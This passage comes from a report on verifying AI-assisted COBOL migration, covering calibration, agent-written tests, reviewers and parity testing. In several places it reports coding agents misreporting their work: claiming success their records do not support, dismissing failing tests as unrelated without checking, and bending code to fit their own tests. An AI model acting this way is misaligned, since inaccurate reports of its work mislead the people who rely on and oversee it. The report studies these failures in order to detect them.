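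Hidden tests failed 57% of the steps for which agents gave a clean report, compared with 65% of all steps. For Claude Opus 5.5, the two rates were 26% and 43%, and for Grok 4.7 they were 82% and 86%. A clean report from Opus 5.5 therefore roughly doubled the odds that the work was right. The same effect on COBOL would raise the 35% in the example to a little over 50%. The effect would probably be smaller there, though, because an agent can admit a fault only if it has some sign of one.

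Agents also overstate their success in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) checked 435 reports from real sessions with developers and found that 37% contained at least one claim that went beyond the agent's own records or contradicted them. It also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and 69% of those overstated success. In one case, an agent said its repair ensured that a database's tables would exist, but its code discarded every command that would have created them because each command began with a comment. The user found out by restarting the server and getting the same errors.

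Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares an agent's report with the record of what it did. This can expose an agent that claims to have run tests when it ran none. It would be less useful in the payroll case, where an agent could describe every command and result accurately even though its code calculates the wrong deduction.

### What compiler messages can repair

COBOLAssist shows how much an agent can gain when compiler errors are fed back to its model. Dau and colleagues first collected 876 COBOL programs written by three models and sorted the 980 errors reported by the GnuCOBOL compiler into three classes. Incomplete code leaves a statement or block unclosed, such as an IF without its END-IF. Syntax errors break the rules for arranging a program, such as declaring its block of shared fields twice. Type-related errors involve the wrong kind of data, such as text in a numeric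 field.

Misused program structures made up 35% of the models' errors, compared with 20% in a 1974 study of human programmers. Another 17% came from misusing built-in functions, a type of error absent from the 1974 study.

COBOLAssist allows up to three rounds of repair and stops as soon as the program compiles. The table shows results on COBOLEval before and after the repairs. The last column is the second divided by the first. GPT-4o made the repairs for Bloop's model, which does not follow instructions.

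| Model | Compiled | Passed all tests | Share of compiled programs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.7% → 21.4% | 3.6% → 7.1% | 26% → 33% |
| GPT-4 | 31.9% → 55.2% | 9.1% → 22.6% | 29% → 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.5% → 64.4% | 8.2% → 15.1% | 28% → 23% |
| GPT-4o | 41.8% → 95.9% | 16.4% → 29.5% | 39% → 31% |
| Bloop's COBOL model | 74.7% → 97.9% | 10.3% → 11.7% | 14% → 12% |

The compiler's messages helped GPT-4o. When it tried to improve its programs without them, only 54.8% compiled and 20.5% passed the tests. But for three of the five models, programs that compiled after the repairs were less likely to be correct than those that compiled before. GPT-4o's repairs added 54 compiling programs per 100 tasks, but only about 13 of those (24%) passed the tests, compared with 39% of the programs that compiled at the first attempt, though the repaired programs may have been for harder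 tasks.

More rounds of compiler feedback would not solve this. Allowing five rounds instead of three raised GPT-4o's pass rate only from 29.5% to 30.1%. The prompt includes an instruction to make the program "logically sound", but once the program compiles, there are no more compiler messages to send back, and any errors the compiler did not detect remain in the program.

### Measuring confidence

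Agents report success as a yes or a no, but a probability that the code is correct would be more useful. An organization could then send the programs with low probabilities to its few COBOL experts and spend less time on the others, provided the probabilities are accurate.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025), in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, compare it to a weather forecast: of 100 days with a 90% forecast of rain, about 90 should be wet. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers put predictions with similar confidence into groups, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps according to the size of the groups:

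ECE = Σ (*nₘ* / *n*) × |accuracy*ₘ* − confidence*ₘ*|.

Here *nₘ* is the number of predictions in group *m*, and *n* is the total number.

Suppose an agent writes 100 programs. It gives 60 of them a 90% chance of being right, and 45 (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 a 60% chance, and 12 (30%) are right. The gaps between predicted and actual success are 15 and 30 percentage points. Weighting each gap by its share of the programs gives an expected calibration error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.21.

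Campos and colleagues point out that a low error can be misleading. In this example, 57 of the 100 programs are right, so an agent that gave every program a 57% chance of being right would have an error of zero, but its confidence would not help anyone choose which programs to check. Confidence also has to be higher for right programs than for wrong ones. Researchers often measure this as the chance that an agent gives a randomly chosen right program higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

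Agents overestimate how often their code is correct, and they barely distinguish correct changes from wrong ones. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from late 2025 on 100 programming tasks. After an agent finished a task, a second agent built on the same model, which could explore the code but not run the tests, estimated the chance that the proposed change was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of its changes were correct. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. When a correct change was compared with a wrong one, the correct one received the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time.

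Telling the second agent to look for bugs reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Opus 4.5. In one case, an agent with the ordinary instruction gave an 85% chance of success to a plausible one-line change that in fact failed. The agent told to look for bugs found that a later step would drop the new field, and gave the change 25%. But GPT-5.2-Codex mostly just became more pessimistic, lowering its estimates about equally for right and wrong changes.

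Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from the probabilities it assigns to each token as it writes. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) tested 23 uncertainty measures, most of them based on such probabilities, on four small open models writing Python. None consistently separated correct programs from incorrect ones. On one set of problems, the average token probability was only about one percentage point higher for correct programs than for incorrect ones.

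A token's probability reflects how well it fits the text before it, and wrong code can fit well. `COMPUTE INTEREST` and `COMPUTE INTEREST ROUNDED` are both ordinary COBOL, so both can be probable even when only one does what the bank needs. Training can also raise a model's confidence without making it a better guide to correctness. After one of the models was trained to follow instructions, its average token probability on wrong programs rose from 87% to 92%, with no clear improvement in how well the probabilities distinguished correct programs from wrong ones.

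### Confidence in unfamiliar code

Distribution shift can make calibration much worse, because accuracy can fall while confidence stays high. In Rathnasuriya and Yang's results, CodeLlama solved 46% of simple Python problems, with an average token probability of about 92%. On harder problems that used many libraries, it solved fewer than 7%, but the average token probability rose to about 96%, and every program in the top quarter by confidence failed. A bank that had set a confidence threshold on the simple problems would have accepted programs that failed on the harder ones.

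The most relevant comparison of languages is *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025), which tested six models on multiple-choice questions about 37 languages, including COBOL, Fortran and Ada. It found more overconfidence in rarer languages, with a correlation of 0.80 between confidence and a language's rank on GitHub. It lists COBOL among the languages in which models did poorly and were more overconfident, but gives no calibration error for it. The paper is also not entirely consistent, since one passage describes greater overestimation where models perform better. The effect was weaker in a code-writing test, which included Ada but not COBOL.

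A model could be well calibrated overall but badly overconfident in COBOL. Suppose it gives 70% confidence to each of 1,000 programs, and gets 80% of 800 Python programs right but only 30% of 200 COBOL programs. That makes 700 right answers in all, so its overall calibration looks perfect, although its confidence in COBOL is 40 points too high. Campos and colleagues therefore adjusted confidence separately for groups of tasks, such as those in one language or of similar complexity. These separate adjustments predicted correctness better than a single adjustment for all tasks.

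No published study appears to have measured how well calibrated models are on COBOL code. The closest is *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues, 2026), which concerns explanations of COBOL. Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarized passages from a sample credit card system that Amazon published. The researchers scored each summary from 0 to 10, using the model's token probabilities and a second AI check for omissions, and mainframe experts then judged the summaries.

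| Confidence score | Summaries | Acceptable to experts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 17 | 16 |
| 4 to 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Below 4 | 3 | 0 |

The scores were clearly somewhat informative. For example, one summary that misread nested PERFORM statements scored only 5.5. But the paper describes a test of 100 passages and reports results for 30, and 16 out of 17 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 71%. The passages also came from a public demonstration program. A good score for explaining code is weak evidence that a model can tell when its own COBOL is wrong.

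An organization could build its own calibration data by recording an agent's confidence in each program and, later, whether the program was correct. Some evidence supports doing this locally. Koohestani and Sergeyuk, in *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, found that one general adjustment did not consistently make confidence more useful to programmers, while adjustments for individual users could help if there was enough data. But someone has to establish which programs were correct, which is difficult for a legacy system. If silent errors go into the records as successes, the agent will seem better calibrated than it is.

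### Tests that share the mistake

Agents often write their own tests. These can catch slips, where the code doesn't do what the agent intended. They are much less likely to catch a misreading of the old program, because the agent uses the same understanding to write the code and to decide the expected answer. If an agent wrongly assumes that a bank rounds daily interest, it will write Java that pays $0.20 and a test that expects $0.20, and the test will pass even though the old program pays $0.19.

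Suppose 60 of 100 programs are right, 10 contain a slip and 30 rest on a misreading. If the agent's tests catch nine of the slips and none of the misreadings, 91 programs pass, and 31 of those, about a third, are wrong.

In practice, an agent's own passing tests can be weak evidence that its code is correct. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 73 tasks in modern languages, each of which extended one software feature over several stages. The agents' own tests passed at the end of 74% of the stages. Hidden tests of the new behavior passed in 52.7% of those stages, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. When an agent had failed the previous stage but its own tests passed in the current one, the hidden tests passed only 24.5% of the time. Agents failed to notice the earlier error in 95% of the stages that followed a failure. When they did notice it, they repaired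 it in 34 of 50 cases, so they had more trouble finding errors than fixing them.

More thorough tests helped somewhat. The code passed the hidden tests in 55% of stages where the agent's own tests covered every requirement, compared with 42% where they covered only some. But a test can cover the right requirement and check for the wrong result. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages where the agent's tests covered every requirement and the code passed them but failed the hidden tests. In 34 of these stages, the specification had stated the correct result outright.

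Agents also discounted failing tests. In 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent called the failure unrelated or older than its changes 321 times. It had checked this by running the test on the original code in only 23 of those cases.

Zeng and colleagues saw a more direct conflict in a mail program, where an agent using Qwen 3.8 Max reversed a command's arguments to match a test it had written, although the official standard in its files gave the correct order. Successful runs differed from failed ones mainly in what the agent compared its work with. In one migration, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a software library without being asked, which changed how the application handled two web requests. In a successful run, the agent made the same upgrade, but it compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the change.

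## Whether human and AI reviewers catch the errors

When an agent misreads a program and bases its tests on the same misreading, the tests will not catch the error. The usual safeguard is for a person or a second model to review the new code, or a description of the old code.

Reviewing COBOL takes more than a knowledge of COBOL. Suppose an agent adds this line to a payroll program:

```cobol
MOVE YTD-PAY TO RPT-YTD-PAY.
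```

The line moves `YTD-PAY`, which is `PIC 9(6)V99`, to `RPT-YTD-PAY`, which is `PIC 9(5)V99`, so an employee who has earned $104,250.00 this year appears in the report with $4,250.00. To see the fault, a reviewer has to look up both declarations, one of which may be in a copybook that the agent never touched, and remember that MOVE drops digits on the left when the receiving field is too short. The reviewer also has to know that somebody at the organization earns $100,000 or more, because otherwise the line causes no error.

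A lost business rule is harder to spot because every line of the new code can still be correct. If a migrated program leaves out a fee waiver for customers over 65, a reviewer who doesn't already know about the waiver can find the omission only by checking each rule in the old program against the new one.

### Explanations with parts missing

A model can explain the old program in English so that people who don't read COBOL can check its rules. But a fluent explanation can hide an omission, because it seems complete to anyone who hasn't seen the code.

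Rosenbaum's *Can Claude Code Really Understand COBOL Applications?* describes a test on two real programs that calculated Medicare payments. Rosenbaum co-founded Swimm, which sells software for analyzing legacy code and gains if general-purpose agents do badly. Swimm removed the programs' comments and had Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, extract the business rules from each program three times.

On the smaller program (4,692 lines), the agent's output mentioned 69% to 86% of the paragraphs. On the larger one (18,835 lines), it mentioned only 24% to 35%. The paragraphs from which no run extracted any rules included the main payment calculation, 70 lines that determine whether a claim gets paid and cap the patient's share.

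Swimm then audited 280 rules from the best run on the smaller program. It found 20 with descriptions too vague to use (such as "Sum, move, zero"), 7 with the wrong source or date, and 11 that had lost a condition. For one of those 11, the original program calculates a payment rate only if the number of units is above 0 and below 32. The agent's version left out the lower limit, so a program built from it would pay claims with no units.

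The number of rules from the larger program ranged from 140 to 226 across the three runs. The run with the most rules also had the most errors, including nine wrong dollar amounts. For example, it gave a 2016 payment limit as $1,300 instead of $1,288. A person reading the explanation would have no reason to doubt that figure, but a short script could flag any number in an explanation that doesn't appear in the source.

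Rosenbaum is too pessimistic in arguing that better prompts can't fix the gaps, on the grounds that an agent chooses what to read next and nothing guarantees that it visits every paragraph. A harness could list every paragraph with an ordinary parser and send the agent back to those it skipped. This would fix the coverage but not the dropped conditions. Swimm recommends tools that parse the whole program by fixed rules, but the article has no results from such a tool on the same two programs. Newer models would probably also do better than Opus 4.6.

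### Running the program to check the explanation

*LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Thiyagarajan, 2026), a benchmark from Kalmantic, tests models' explanations of code without relying on a reader's judgment. Models document 200 public COBOL programs, and the benchmark searches the documents for testable claims, such as that a premium equals a base rate times a risk factor. It then runs the original program on chosen inputs to check whether each claim holds.

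Half of a model's score is the share of claims that hold. Another 30% is for how many of the program's rules, data structures and calls the document covers, measured by comparing words. The last 20% is for documentation quality and depends on features such as section headings, reading level and valid references to line numbers.

| System | Overall | Coverage | Documentation quality | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
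| Legacy Insights | 92% | 94% | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90% | 96% | 78% | 91% |
| AWS Transform | 88% | 98% | 68% | 91% |
| IBM Granite 13B | 87% | 93% | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 92% | 71% | 89% |

Nikita and Thiyagarajan conclude that specialized COBOL tools do significantly better than general models, but their table doesn't support this. The behavior scores are all within two points of each other, and Legacy Insights leads only because of its documentation quality. If documentation quality were left out, AWS Transform would come first, Claude Sonnet 4 second, and Legacy Insights third.

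A behavior score of 90% means that roughly one claim in ten failed, and a document can pass the benchmark with 45% of its claims false. The method can also accept a claim that omits a condition. For example, if a document said that Medicare pays whenever the units are below 32, a test with 10 units would confirm it, and only a test with zero units would expose the error. The harness can't run database queries or CICS commands, so it checks descriptions of them against fixed patterns. There are no scores for human experts.

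The coverage scores, all above 90%, look far better than Swimm's results, but the programs were much shorter, at 300 to 5,000 lines. A document can also contain the words of a rule and still state it incorrectly.

### Linking each rule to the code

A reviewer can check an explanation of code much faster if every sentence points to the lines it came from. *Leveraging Generative AI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL and PL/I* (Kalohia, 2026) describes a tool that provides these references. An ordinary parser first identifies the program's structure, data flows and external calls. An OpenAI model then turns those facts into business rules in a fixed format, and the tool rejects references to paragraphs or fields that don't exist. *Using GenAI for Extracting Business Requirements from Legacy COBOL Code and PL/I* (Kalohia and Liubushak, 2025), published on the website of the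 IT services company EPAM, presents the approach as part of a commercial platform.

The test covered 3.4 million lines of code at a financial company. Experts wrote a reference set of 984 business rules for 158 of the 881 programs. Two experts judged a sample of the tool's rules, with a third settling disagreements, and found 93% of the sample correct.

That figure is the tool's precision, the share of the rules it reports that are right. Its recall, the share of the program's rules that it finds, could be much lower. If a program had 1,000 rules and the tool reported 500, of which 465 were right, its precision would be 93% and its recall 46.5%. Kalohia gives no figure for recall but names missed rules as one of the tool's main failures. A reviewer can also use the links to look for missed rules, by listing the passages of code that no rule is linked to.

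The most useful part of the study is a comparison with people doing the same work.

| Programs | Human errors | Tool errors | Human hours | Tool hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online COBOL | 2,230 | 2,398 | 5,440 | 1,630 |
| Batch COBOL | 1,789 | 1,935 | 3,520 | 1,100 |
| CICS | 898 | 1,022 | 1,536 | 470 |
| JCL | 575 | 595 | 390 | 120 |

In total, the tool made 458 more errors than the human analysts, an increase of about 8%, and saved 7,566 hours, or 16.5 hours for each extra error. That trade may be worthwhile, but the paper doesn't define an error or separate serious errors from trivial ones. One extra error that changes a payment to every customer could cost more than all the saved hours are worth.

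The human analysts covered about 313 lines an hour. At that pace, one person would need about 60 hours to go through the larger Medicare program, and an agent can rewrite code much faster than that.

### Experts disagree, and automatic scores don't help

Organizations would like to score explanations automatically and send only the bad ones to experts. *Leveraging LLMs for Legacy Code Modernization* (Diggs, Doyle and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research nonprofit MITRE, tested this approach on two languages with even less public code than COBOL. Four models wrote comments for a module of a hospital records system in MUMPS and for a Walmart file manager in mainframe assembly language. Four MUMPS experts and five mainframe experts then rated these comments and the original programmers' comments without using automatic scores.

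The experts gave GPT-4 Turbo's comments on MUMPS code an average of 9.1 out of 10 for factual accuracy, and all four models' comments were more readable than the originals. On assembly code, the best model's comments scored 6.5 for accuracy, compared with 7.3 for the original programmers' comments.

The experts agreed fairly well about MUMPS, with inter-rater reliability between 0.65 and 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On assembly language, reliability was between 0.12 and 0.22, which means that people with decades of mainframe experience barely agreed on which comments were useful, complete or true.

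None of the automatic scores that Diggs and colleagues tested was a good substitute for the experts. The scores measured the code's complexity, the comment's readability and its similarity to the original programmer's comment. The highest correlation with any expert rating was 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in that rating.

Disagreement among the experts explains some of this. If their average rating has reliability *r*, no score can be expected to correlate with it more strongly than √*r*. This limit is only 0.35 to 0.47 for assembly language, but it is 0.81 to 0.94 for MUMPS, so the problem there must be the scores themselves. Scores that measure resemblance can miss an error that reverses the meaning. For example, "charges $25 if the balance is below zero" and "charges $25 if the balance is above zero" differ by only one word.

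The models date from early 2024 and newer ones would write better comments, but a measure that compares words would still be flawed. MITRE's *Legacy IT Modernization with AI* (2025) reached the same conclusion about automatic measures and recommended close human supervision of AI on critical systems. *Can Developers Prompt?* (2024), a controlled experiment on code documentation, concluded that experts still have to assess the results.

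### Models that grade COBOL

A model judge is an AI model that reviews or grades another model's work. Unlike a word-matching score, it can consider what the code does. IBM evaluates its COBOL-to-Java translator with model judges and rule-based checkers, which examine code without running it. One checker looks at every variable that a COBOL paragraph reads or changes and checks that the Java reads or changes the same one.

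In *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation*, Froimovich, Gal and colleagues (2025) planted three faults in the Java translation of a COBOL paragraph that saves a customer record. The Java used the wrong name for the customer number, caught the wrong type of exception when the save failed, and passed the wrong setting to the command that stops the program. The checkers found the first and third faults, while the model judge found only the second. The judge also reported a problem that didn't exist, rated the faulty stop command as equivalent to the original, and gave the translation 5 out of 7, "mostly accurate". One example can't establish a detection rate, but it shows that each method can catch faults the other misses.

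Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *Beyond Blind Spots*. They had a model write 100 COBOL programs with deliberate errors, which experts confirmed. Four AI judges that IBM used in production then reviewed the programs and found about 45% to 63% of the errors. The judges were particularly bad at noticing missing code, such as a check that a file had opened correctly, and at following the order in which statements run.

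The true rates were probably lower, because the researchers' estimate of the number of errors in each program included only those that the judge or a rule-based checker found. Suppose the checker finds 60 errors and the judge finds 50, with 25 on both lists. Together they find 85, so the judge's rate appears to be 59%. But the judge catches only 25 of the checker's 60, or 42%. If that is also its rate on all the other errors, the program has about 120 errors, including some that both missed.

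Telling the judges what the checker had found raised their rates to between 48% and 74%. But with these hints, the judges reported only 45% to 70% of the problems they had found without hints. Running each judge both with and without hints and combining the two lists might avoid this loss.

IBM also has a method for choosing among judges. Fandina, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Validation of LLM-based Evaluators for Software Engineering Artifacts*, created a good, a middling and a poor version of each translation, summary or program. A judge's score is the share of pairs in which it rated the better version higher. Careful selection raised the score from below 0.7 to above 0.9 on some COBOL tasks. But the researchers first discarded examples whose order other models couldn't confirm. The test therefore excludes errors that models in general can't detect, which matter most for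 deciding whether to trust a judge.

### False alarms

The best evidence that AI reviewers can review code in a rare language comes from Verilog, a chip design language. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty Verilog modules. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, far better than IBM's older judges did on COBOL. However, the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules.

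When most programs are correct, a reviewer with a high false-alarm rate will raise far more false objections than real ones. OpenAI's migration score, if it counts whole programs, implies that 21 of every 1,000 migrated programs are faulty. A reviewer that catches 96.5% of the faulty programs will flag about 20 of them. If it also rejects 2% of the correct programs, it will raise about 20 false alarms, and about half of its objections will be real. If it rejects 59% of them, it will raise about 578 false alarms, and only about one objection in 30 will be real. The experts who have to check these objections may well stop reading them carefully.

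Asking an AI reviewer for more detail can make its reviews worse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that more elaborate prompts could make models more likely to criticize correct code and to defend a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation. A human reviewer who doesn't know the language well would struggle to reject such an explanation.

### When the translation depends on the spelling

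In *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs*, Ackerman, Ibraheem and colleagues (2025) tested whether IBM's translator gives equivalent results for trivially different versions of a program, as a reviewer who checks one translation might assume. They took 22 COBOL paragraphs from a demonstration insurance system and made about nine altered versions of each. The changes included new variable names, extra spaces, different line breaks and different capitalization, none of which affects what a COBOL program does.

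They then applied 12 yes-or-no checks to the Java, such as whether it compiled, whether it used the right variables and whether a model judge gave it at least 5 out of 7. On average, 29% of harmless changes altered the result of at least one check. Some of the altered results were improvements, and the judge's verdict was among the least stable checks, so the figure doesn't measure how often translations broke. The translator also appears to run on an 8-billion-parameter model, which is tiny by current standards.

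Renaming variables had the largest effect, especially when the new names were gibberish. The translator evidently relied on names to work out what the code did. That is risky in old programs, where names can be cryptic or out of date. If a programmer in 1994 reused a field called `INTEREST` to hold a late fee, a model may describe the fee as interest, and a human reviewer who also relies on the name may accept the description.

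The same sensitivity could help find errors. An organization could have an agent translate several harmless variants of each program, then send the program to an expert if the translations behave differently from one another. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but it would miss any mistake the agent makes in every translation.

### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the author. If two models each independently misread a passage 10% of the time, both will misread it 1% of the time. If they learned the same wrong idea from similar public code, both may misread it nearly 10% of the time. Colombo and colleagues also compare the work of three different models in their method for scoring COBOL summaries, and they treat agreement between the models as evidence of truth. This is reasonable for random errors but not for gaps the models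 share.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) reports small experiments that tested Claude on two kinds of fault. Claude reviewed five short Python functions with textbook faults, such as a loop that stops one step early, and found every fault in all five attempts. When it reviewed functions that broke the conventions of a particular industry, it still found most of the faults, but it never noticed that one function used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between two dates. In all five attempts, it raised a different concern about that function and declared it correct.

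A third experiment used four reviewers, two based on Anthropic models and the others on models from OpenAI and Google. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini found the swap every time, while the other three never did, and Claude described the wrong values as the official ones. All four missed a violation of a medical coding rule in all 20 attempts. The experiments had only five functions each, and Zietsman planted the faults, so the rates mean little. But the pattern is consistent with reviewers recognizing only the rules they have learned, which would exclude a bank's private rule about its older accounts because no public model was trained on it.

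In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers from different companies on a larger set, with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining different models. Some of the records are also doubtful, and Song excluded one set because its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files.

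Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. Using an AI reviewer from another company is still worthwhile because it costs little. For rules that no model has learned, somebody at the organization has to give the reviewer a written statement of the rule.

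### Human reviewers

No published experiment seems to have planted errors in AI-written COBOL, Fortran or MUMPS and counted how many human reviewers found. The MITRE study comes closest, but its experts rated comments instead of looking for errors in code. In the COBOL-Coder study, developers ranked programs against each other, which doesn't show how many errors they missed. Kalohia's human analysts made 5,492 errors while documenting 3.4 million lines of old code, but they weren't reviewing code written by an agent.

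This gap is serious because human review is the safeguard that vendors and government advisers most often recommend. A useful experiment would give COBOL programmers changes containing silent errors, such as a missing ROUNDED or a field one digit too short, and record which errors they caught and how long they took. Half of the programmers could also get an AI explanation of each change, since it might save them time or might persuade them that a wrong change was right.

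Reviewers' experience may help less than expected, because models make some mistakes that people don't, such as the misused functions and unclosed blocks that Dau and colleagues found. A compiler catches those, but nobody seems to have compared the silent errors of models and people, which compile but produce wrong results. A reviewer who has spent 30 years finding colleagues' mistakes may therefore not know where to look for a model's.

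### What reading can find that tests cannot

A test checks only the code that its data causes to run. Suppose a pension program has a special rule for workers hired before 1975. If the test data contains no such worker, a new version of the program can omit the rule and still pass every test. Someone who reads the old program will see the rule even if no one currently qualifies for it.

Reading can also find dead code, which never runs under any conditions. Tests can't identify it, because code that didn't run in a test might still run at the end of the year. Kalohia's tool looks for dead code by tracing the possible routes through a program, so that an organization doesn't pay to migrate it. An agent can cause a silent error by removing code that only looks dead, for instance if an ALTER statement makes that code reachable.

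Other rules still run but no longer serve a purpose. Swimm's *blackbox to blueprint extracting business logic from cobol applications* notes that old systems often contain obsolete rules that nobody removed, and it can be unclear which ones are still in force. A test that compares the old and new programs would require the new one to keep them all. Google Cloud's *Extract business rules* advises mainframe teams to check extracted rules with the people who own the business process before modernizing.

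A careful reader can establish that the pension program adds 2% for workers hired before 1975, but the pension fund's lawyers have to determine whether it still owes them that money. As with the bank's truncated interest, reviewers can't tell from the code what its programmers intended. *The Code of Theseus* (2026), which studied agents that rebuild software from recovered design documents, had the same limitation.

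## Testing new code against the old system

Testers have to know what a new program should output before they can test it. A migration avoids most of the work of deciding this because testers can use the old program's output as the expected result, even if nobody remembers why the old program works as it does.

This advantage is easy to lose because it depends on running the old program. Sanders (2026), in *Mainframe modernization is a verification problem*, describes a Java version of READACCT, a small COBOL program that reports on credit card accounts. The model that wrote the Java also wrote its tests and made up the account file they used. That file contained plain ASCII text, which the Java could read, while the real one uses EBCDIC and mainframe number formats. The Java passed every test, but Sanders expects it to crash on real account data. The tests never ran the COBOL, so they could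 show only that the Java matched the model's interpretation of it. This is only one program, and Sanders works for Mechanical Orchard, which sells a competing method.

### The steps of a parity test

Suppose a bank has migrated its overnight interest job to Java. Engineers first save the files and database tables as they stood before one night's run, along with everything the old job produced. They then run the Java program on the saved data and compare its results with the old job's. AWS's *Testing*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, describes this process for mainframe migrations. AWS also points out that both programs must start from the same data. If some accounts have already received that night's interest, the balances will differ even if the Java code is correct.

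The engineers then hold constant everything else that could vary. Both programs must use the same date, or one may calculate an extra day's interest. If the job requests an exchange rate from another system, a stand-in called a mock returns the recorded rate to both programs.

After running both programs, the engineers normalize the outputs by removing differences that don't matter, such as the character code or the time printed on a report. Converting the character code can corrupt numbers. The packed decimal amount 12345.67 ends in the byte `7C`, which is also the EBCDIC code for the @ sign. A converter that treats the whole record as text will change that byte to `40`, the ASCII code for @, and the amount will no longer have a valid sign. *COBOL to Java and Newspapers Still Get Delivered* (De Marco, Iancu and Asinofsky, 2018) reports that the New York Times had to write its own conversion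 software when it moved its home delivery system from COBOL to Java, and that this software slowed down testing and introduced errors. Normalization can also hide real faults. If the engineers sort both output files before comparing them, they won't notice if the new program writes records in an order that the next job can't use.

The comparison should cover database changes and messages to other systems as well as the final report. Someone then has to investigate each difference, which may come from the translation, the test equipment or an acceptable change of platform. Testing took 70% to 80% of the time on the Times project, which finished a year late. The team already used an automatic translator, which predated today's AI models, so writing the Java faster would have done little to shorten testing.

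### The arithmetic of rare cases

If a branch of the program runs for only one record in 100,000, the chance that it never runs in a replay of 50,000 records is

(1 − 1/100,000)^50,000 ≈ 61%.

The engineers would need about 300,000 records for a 95% chance of running the branch at least once. One run may not be enough, since the branch might fail only for negative amounts.

A replay without failures also gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the new program fails on a fraction *p* of records, then *n* random records will all pass with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. This probability is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* passes the engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 50,000 records the limit is 6 in 100,000, which would allow up to 600 wrong results a night at a bank with ten million accounts.

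The 3/*n* rule holds only if the test records are like a random sample of real work. A file from one night in March contains no year-end processing, however many records it has. The rule also fails for records that an agent has used to correct its code. An agent that keeps making changes until 50,000 records match may have fitted its program to those records, so the engineers need to hold back other records for a final test.

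### Computing inputs for each branch

Engineers can use symbolic execution to find an input that reaches a given branch, instead of waiting for a rare record to turn up. This method treats the program's inputs as unknowns and collects the conditions that lead to that branch along a particular path through the code. A constraint solver then looks for values that satisfy all the conditions. If a pension rule applies only to workers hired before 1975 with more than 30 years of service, the solver might produce a worker hired in 1974 with 31 years.

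*Automated Testing of COBOL to Java Transformation* (Hans, Kumar et al., 2025) describes a tool that IBM built on this method to test its COBOL-to-Java translator. The tool finds inputs for one COBOL paragraph at a time and runs the paragraph on a mainframe under a debugger. Wherever the COBOL would call a database, the debugger skips the call and supplies a value. The tool then turns the recorded outputs into tests for the Java. The expected answers therefore come from the real COBOL running on IBM's own platform, which avoids the problem with READACCT.

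On programs from two IBM demonstration systems, the tool reached every branch in 43 of the 51 paragraphs that had more than one route. Hans and colleagues list Java test results for ten paragraphs, and nine passed all their tests. The tenth contained a loop of this form, here with shorter names:

```cobol
PERFORM VARYING I FROM 1 BY 1
    UNTIL I > MAX-ROUNDS OR STOP-FLAG = 'Y'
```

The model had translated the condition as follows:

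```java
while (i <= maxRounds && stopFlag == 'N')
```

The COBOL loop continues as long as the flag is anything other than Y, while the Java loop continues only if it is N. If the flag is blank, the COBOL loop runs and the Java loop doesn't. A person writing tests would probably have tried only Y and N, and both tests would have passed. The solver could pick any character, including a blank.

*SEDCoT* (2026) found a similar advantage in translations from COBOL to C. Model-written tests covered about as many lines and branches as tests from symbolic execution, sometimes slightly more. But the models tended to choose ordinary inputs such as "hello", while symbolic execution produced odd ones that exposed hidden faults. Test sets with equal coverage can therefore differ a good deal in the faults they catch.

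The method is limited mainly by the number of routes through the code, which doubles with each independent IF, so twenty IFs give more than a million routes. IBM's tool therefore tries to cover every branch instead of every route, and stops following loops after a set number of iterations. Because it tests paragraphs separately, it can miss faults in how they interact, such as a jump that should have continued into the next paragraph. COBOL programs often check for a specific database error code, but the translated Java receives a general exception, so some of the COBOL's routes have no matching Java test. Hans and colleagues say that passing the tests increases confidence but can't guarantee equivalence.

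### The Locksmith Loop

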